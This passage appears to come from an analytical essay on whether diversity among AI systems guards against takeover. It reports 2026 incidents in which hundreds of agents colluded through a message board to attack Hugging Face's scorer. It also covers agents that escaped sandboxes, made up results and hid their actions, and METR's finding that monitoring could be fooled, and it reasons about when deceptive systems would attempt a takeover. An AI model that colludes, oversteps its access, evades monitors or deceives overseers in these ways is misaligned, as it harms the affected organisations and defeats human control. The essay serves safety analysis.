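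Many agents also took risks for the group. Some ran experiments that could end their own run or make them fail their own task, because the results would help others. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little computing budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. Volunteers often gave up little, since many thought they would fail anyway. Still, Wijk and colleagues saw no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing, and explicit trades were rare.

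Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 participants gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. The reasons could overlap:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts.
- 25 had received an assignment or were following a division of labor.
- 21 wanted to help other agents or the group.

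Most agents therefore joined because the attack seemed useful to them, not because a leader told them to. They had no agreement before they found the board, and many joined an effort already under way. One wrote that the attack was outside its instructions but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Very few agents refused. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognized the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's computers but continued the attack in other ways. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered the plan manipulative, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none of them did. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to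 do it.

Drexler's conditions help explain why the agents cooperated so easily.

| What should make collusion harder | What happened in the attack |
|---|---|
| Many participants | About 700 took part. |
| A plan that fails if one participant refuses | A refusal made almost no difference. |
| Different histories and opposed objectives | Most were instances of one model and wanted to fool the same scorer. |
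| Limited communication | Any agent that found the board could use it. |
| One-off decisions that others can't observe | Agents interacted for days and posted their results. |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | Agents shared files, plans and discoveries. |

The large number of participants was the only factor that should have made collusion harder, and it didn't prevent collusion. The attack is therefore a poor counterexample to Drexler's view as a whole, but good evidence that having many participants gives little protection alone. It also shows how easily a developer can be wrong about whether its agents can communicate. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too.

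The attack is weaker evidence about premise 4 because the participants were so alike. About 95% were instances of a single internal research model and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, so they were closer to one system running many times than to 700 different systems. Agents often understood one another's very cryptic messages immediately, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Agents from rival developers might have found one another's messages harder to understand.

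An OpenAI researcher also said that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of their willingness to help. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to take control from people. The attack shows that AI agents can organize quickly and divide up work without a human plan, but it can't show whether systems with different goals would do the same when the stakes are much higher.

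Some details are also uncertain because Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Their counts of how many agents had a given motive, or considered telling people, are therefore less reliable than the reported size of the message board.

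### Experiments on cooperation between models

Models can cooperate badly even when they try to. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested pairs of models that had to solve a maze together. A strong model did worse with a weaker partner than with another instance of itself, and results also depended on which model started. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.77 when o3 went first but 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did, partly because o3 sometimes copied its partner's less useful way of communicating. Having the same developer didn't ensure that the two models worked well together.

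More capable models don't necessarily collude more. *Colosseum* (2026) tested whether two agents in a larger group would favor each other when given a secret channel but no instructions to do so. Larger models tended to do this less often. The paper also found no clear relationship between what 19 models wrote to each other and how they acted. These results are exploratory, but they are a reason not to judge collusion from messages alone.

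In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in a simulated market, with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. Four firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make, and a language model set each firm's price in each of 200 rounds. The models couldn't communicate. Lee instructed them to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention coordination. They could see every firm's prices from the last 20 rounds, their own sales and profits, and short notes they had written to themselves.

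If each firm chose its best price given the others' prices, the price would be about 1.33 and each firm would earn 0.08 per round. If they acted as a monopoly, the price would be 2.05 and each would earn 0.20. But a firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34 and reduce the others' earnings to 0.08, so colluding requires each firm to give up the extra profit from undercutting the others.

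Lee measured collusion by placing average profit on a linear scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit. When one model ran all four firms, Claude scored 0.79, Gemini 0.72, DeepSeek 0.24 and GPT −0.15. GPT's firms often set prices so high that they lost customers, so their low score doesn't mean that they competed.

Lee then mixed the models and ran each market 20 times:

| Models in the market | Collusion score | Average score of the same models in unmixed markets |
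|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |

On average, the mixed markets scored 0.31 and the unmixed ones 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38). Gemini and Claude colluded almost perfectly despite coming from different developers. The market with all four models is the best evidence that diversity helps, because its average profits were close to the competitive level. Lee calls the drop in profits significant (*p* = 0.017), but the *p*-value rises to 0.117 after a correction for testing seven mixed markets.

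Some differences between systems did make joint behavior less stable. Prices settled in at least 14 of 20 runs in every market without GPT, but in no more than five in any market with it. This supports Drexler's view that one uncooperative participant can spoil an arrangement. However, collusion on prices is unusually easy to spoil, because any firm that cuts its price takes customers from all the others. In the attack on Hugging Face, an agent that refused to take part did not hinder the others.

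The market also shows that the system that starts a joint action doesn't have to gain the most from it. Gemini always opened at a price of 3.00 and tended to keep prices high, but DeepSeek and Claude earned more in markets they shared with it by charging slightly less. Similarly, a system that moved first could make a takeover worthwhile for more cautious systems, even if it bore most of the risk itself.

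In a related experiment, which Lee summarizes, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) also found that different developers' models often collude. Pairs of models drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as the two firms in a market and chose how much to sell. Pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the models not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but external enforcement did. This fits Drexler's emphasis on how people arrange AI systems, although firms in a market have much less to gain from evading enforcement than AI systems that could take control.

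## Whether early failures would be noticed and acted on

Premise 5 of the diversity argument is that early failures are visible, survivable and acted on. The incidents of 2026 are a reasonable test of how well people notice and act on such failures. They are weaker evidence about when systems will fail, because that depends partly on what much more capable systems would choose to do.

### Whether a dangerous system would wait

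In the thread under Hubinger's 2020 post, Hubinger and Shah disagreed about whether deceptive systems would give any warning. Hubinger expected them to wait and then act together. Shah objected that this would require the systems' collective abilities to jump suddenly from barely deceiving anyone to carrying out a takeover. Shah argued that if those abilities grow gradually, people should see clumsy attempts first.

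Another participant answered that no jump is necessary. Systems can gradually get better at taking over the world, at deceiving people, and at judging whether a takeover would succeed. But if they become good at deception and at judging their chances before they are able to take over, they will know that an early attempt would fail and won't make one. The first attempt that people see will then probably succeed. A mutiny can develop in the same way. The crew's discontent grows slowly, but the captain sees no small mutinies beforehand because the sailors keep quiet until enough of them have joined.

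Shah replied that the early warnings to look for are smaller deceptions that succeed, not failed takeovers. For example, an AI system might trick a chief executive into giving it all of a company's money and then spend the money on something else. The other participant doubted that a system with long-term plans would do this, because the executive would try to recover the money and would at least shut the system down, but accepted that some systems might try it anyway. Being shut down afterwards might not deter a system with a short-term goal, and another system might use the money to set up a copy of itself in a country where the executive couldn't reach it.

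Shah expected such cases by default, since people deceive one another all the time without waiting until they can take over the world. Shah eventually agreed that there might be no failed takeover before a successful one, but didn't think this mattered much for predicting the future.

Shah also gave rough probabilities for different kinds of warning, assuming that abilities grow without jumps and that the problem is still unsolved by the time AI systems able to cause the damage in question are doing a significant amount of work. The probabilities were 95% for a warning with some real damage, mostly to trust; 90% for one comparable to things the law punishes; 60% for one with a lot of damage that would be huge news; and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world. The AI agents that broke into other organizations' computers in 2026 did something that is a crime when people do it, so Shah's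 second kind of warning has arguably already happened.

### How differences among systems affect the warning

Shah listed five ways people might get a warning, and the two disagreed about how many of those ways depend on differences among systems.

| How the warning comes about | Effect of differences among systems |
|---|---|
| A system too crude to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad, which shows how more capable ones would behave. | Little |
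| A misaligned system tries to deceive people and they catch it. | Shah: little. Hubinger: more likely, because a coordinated group makes fewer mistakes. |
| A misaligned system that is about to be replaced tries a plan that will probably fail. | Shah: little. Hubinger: more likely, because the successor may have different goals. |
| A person demonstrates that a system is misaligned. | Little |
| Another AI system demonstrates it. | More likely, because the other system may not share the fault. |

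Differences between AI systems help most clearly when one system will be replaced by another. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of getting what it wants if it acts today, while its successor would have a 60% chance next year. If the successor has unrelated goals, the first system gains nothing by waiting, so it might as well try now. But if there is an 80% chance that the successor shares its goals, its chance rises to 48% if it waits, so it has good reason to do so. Hubinger noted that a deceptive system might also have to act early if a rival with different goals could act first.

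The forum essay *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that modern AI development makes early takeover attempts more likely than older arguments assumed. Developers retrain and replace their models often, so a model might expect to lose its current goals before it could take over. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so a model might overestimate its chances of success. The essay notes that a model confident it could pass its goals on to its successor might do that instead of making an early attempt.

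The first attempt would also come earlier if systems misjudged their chances by different amounts. Suppose ten systems all have the same chance of succeeding, and this chance rises slowly over time. Each system acts once it believes the chance has reached 60%, but each misjudges the chance by its own fixed amount, and these errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The most overconfident system acts first, on average when the true chance is only about 29%. A single system, or ten systems that all make the same error, would act at 60% on average. The first attempt would therefore fail about 71% of the time with ten different systems, compared with 40% with one.

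This is an advantage of diversity, although a 29% chance of catastrophe is a terrible risk to take for a warning. The advantage also depends on premises 3 and 4, because most of it disappears if the systems share errors or plan together.

Some of the disagreement was only about what to call a warning. Hubinger counted only obvious real-world harm caused by a deployed model, and compared the distinction to the difference between studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory and having Chernobyl as an example. Shah also counted laboratory findings, provided they could create a consensus among experts. The other participant had originally thought that somebody would have to die or lose millions of dollars, because the purpose of a warning is to persuade people whom ordinary evidence doesn't. The best test for premise 5 is whether developers or governments change what they do, which depends on them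 as well as on the failure.

### What METR found inside four AI companies

In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission.

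According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutdown a high priority. In the terms used here, the agents had not passed their control thresholds. But METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

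METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 documented incidents. In some, agents escaped from their test environments, made up results or tried to hide what they had done. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

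That absence is hard to interpret because we would expect it if no agent wanted long-term power, but also if some did and were waiting. Other evidence from METR makes waiting less likely for these models. Agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. So they seem to be better at doing things than at hiding them, while the argument for waiting depends on the opposite.

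The models also had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which people or other programs can read. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have raised the alarm almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to evade them. This protection could disappear if future models can plan without writing anything down, or if training teaches them to write reasoning that looks harmless.

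### How long it took people to notice

METR's conclusion that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment applies to a company that is actively looking for one, and OpenAI wasn't in July. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behavior and OpenAI's discovery that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. The attack wasn't subtle, since Hugging Face's analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

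Later reviews suggest that people also missed many smaller failures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed its models' activity after July and informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

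People who notice a failure also have to understand what caused it. If a badly configured test caused a break-in, the remedy is to fix the test, but that leaves the cause in place if training taught the model to cheat whenever a task is hard. After the July attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would rerun the models in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behavior disappears. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

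Having several developers did help here. Anthropic searched for incidents of its own soon after OpenAI's disclosure, which is how diversity is supposed to help. But models from Anthropic and Google had already broken into real systems in the spring, during the tests built by Irregular. If either company had noticed and published this straight away, OpenAI might have been warned before July.

### What developers and governments did

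The first measures came within weeks. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning intended for deployment of its latest models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic described pausing some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry has to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

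Eight days later, another OpenAI model, a research model, used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet and communicate with one another when they weren't supposed to. OpenAI fixed these flaws, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It didn't announce this publicly until 23 October.

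At the end of September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

The US government preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

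On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Later that day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI systems should surpass human intelligence, with new safeguards required before each step.

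Amodei also asked for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a proposed law that would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work. White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning an attempt by companies to shape the rules in their own favor, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios report.

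### How much of this was a response to the warnings

The incidents may have had less influence than the order of events suggests. Amodei was already asking for mandatory tests in June, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports, before anyone outside the companies knew of the break-ins. In the September essay, his first reason for slowing down is how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. He also denies that any security incident prompted the November delay.

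Still, Amodei's position changed during the year. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes an earlier statement in which Amodei said much stronger action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. The incidents and the models' growing capabilities probably both contributed, but we can't separate their effects using the public record.

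The link is much clearer for OpenAI's September pause, which followed directly from one model's escape. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a competitive setback in response to a failure that does little harm.

### Whether the response was large enough

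The pauses were short compared with the pace of AI development. The table converts their lengths into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the recent rate of 14 points a year.

| Measure | Length | Progress at the recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.4 points |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days | 0.5 points |
| Anthropic's training delay | at least 6 weeks | at least 1.6 points |
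| Waiting period in Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | 2.3 to 3.5 points |

The effect on progress is probably even smaller than these figures indicate. Anthropic continued its smaller research runs during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and safety work was exempt from the waiting period.

But the companies also wanted time to repair things, and 11 days was enough for OpenAI to find and close several routes to the internet. An 11-day pause and a thorough security review seem about right if the September escape was caused by a configuration error. But if it happened because developers are training models that look for ways around their limits, the pause was much too short even to investigate the cause, which METR thinks can take weeks or months.

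In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works on AI forecasting, takes the more demanding view that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter, so a slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Both think the warnings call for a slower pace, but they differ by years on how much slower, so people can accept the same clear warning and still disagree about how to respond.

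Most of the repairs OpenAI described in October concern containment and monitoring, which are useful but don't change what the models try to do. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah expected AI researchers to correct safety problems rather than "hacking around them and redeploying". The record so far is mixed. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It is too early to know whether this has changed how its models behave.

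### Whether the response lasted

OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, and its September pause lasted 11 days. Two months after the company disclosed the July attack, another of its models had reached the internet without permission. The September escape was much smaller and OpenAI contained it, so the earlier repairs may have limited the damage. But they didn't prevent another failure of the same general kind.

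Other changes have lasted longer. In late October, OpenAI was still training without internet access, and Anthropic planned to extend its delay if its security wasn't good enough by January. These measures are voluntary, however, and Diario TI reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what AI companies say they have done. When METR and Redwood Research published their findings, they had not verified that OpenAI's fixes worked. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run, or will see the new one. In October, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The post takes this as a sign that the delay was real, since a false statement there would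 carry legal risk. But Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, so customers saw little sign of a slowdown.

Having many developers makes this part of premise 5 harder to satisfy. More developers produce more early failures to learn from, but more of them also have to act on each lesson. If a dangerous flaw appears in one system, and each developer independently has a 90% chance of fixing it in its own, all of them will fix it 59% of the time with five developers but only 35% with ten. Amodei makes a similar argument for legislation, saying that a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. OpenAI wants common standards partly so that careful companies don't lose out to faster competitors.

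At the end of November, the developers were still asking for a federal law. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for restrictions, so the warnings of 2026 could yet lead to binding rules. But so far they have mostly led to voluntary measures by the companies that had the failures.

### A decline with no obvious moment to act

The 2026 incidents were recognizable as incidents, so an executive could read about a break-in and order a pause the same day. But people could also lose control so smoothly that no single event prompts them to act.

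Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe such a process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems take over more of this work, these institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or deceiving anybody.

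For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. As companies replace workers with AI, more of the revenue comes from taxes on AI companies, and the government gives those companies more attention. They can use their influence to change the rules in their favor, which speeds up the replacement of workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect people's loss of influence in one area to make losses in others more likely in this way, and they think the process could eventually become irreversible.

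This could happen without ever looking like an emergency. If people's share of all income fell by 10% each year, every year would look much like the one before, including the last year in which people could still reverse the trend. Yet the share would halve in less than seven years and fall to about a tenth of its original level in 22.

A comment under Carlsmith's essay on critical tries makes the related argument that the most likely near-term failure begins with more capable AI making meaningful human control a competitive disadvantage. For instance, a company that checks every decision its AI systems make will be slower than one that doesn't. In the commenter's view, AI systems might gain a decisive advantage later, but only because people had already given up control.

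The commenter also distinguishes a sudden takeover from a gradual loss of control, which matters for premise 5. In a sudden takeover, people may be unable to learn enough from safer situations beforehand. In a gradual loss of control, they could learn, because the same process happens first on a small scale in individual companies and offices. But the commenter expects they won't learn enough without a huge effort.

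Differences among AI systems give little protection against a gradual loss of control driven by competition. Suppose 20 companies use 20 AI systems with entirely different faults, and every system does exactly what its owner wants. The companies will still replace their staff with AI if their competitors do. All five premises of the diversity argument could seem to hold, since no system takes control, fails dangerously or conspires with another, and people fix every visible fault. The loss of control would be gradual, as the argument implies, but without a useful warning.

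A slow decline leaves more time to respond than a sudden takeover, and statisticians already measure some of the relevant trends, such as employment and wages. If the AI systems do what people want, people can also ask them to look for such trends and suggest remedies. This helps only if people act on the advice while they still have the influence to do so. Small disasters along the way might make that harder. If AI advisers mislead politicians or spread false information, for example, the damage to public trust could outweigh the value of these incidents as warnings.

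It would help to decide in advance what should prompt action, as *Preparing for a warning shot* recommends for more sudden failures. Suppose a government acts only when the harm from AI doubles within a year. If the harm grows by 50% a year, the government will never act, even though the harm will be about 58 times as large after ten years. With a fixed limit of ten times the initial level, it would act within six years. Amodei's proposed law would also use thresholds, though the essay gives no values for them. They would apply to individual models' capabilities, so a developer could stay below all of them while people's influence continued to shrink.
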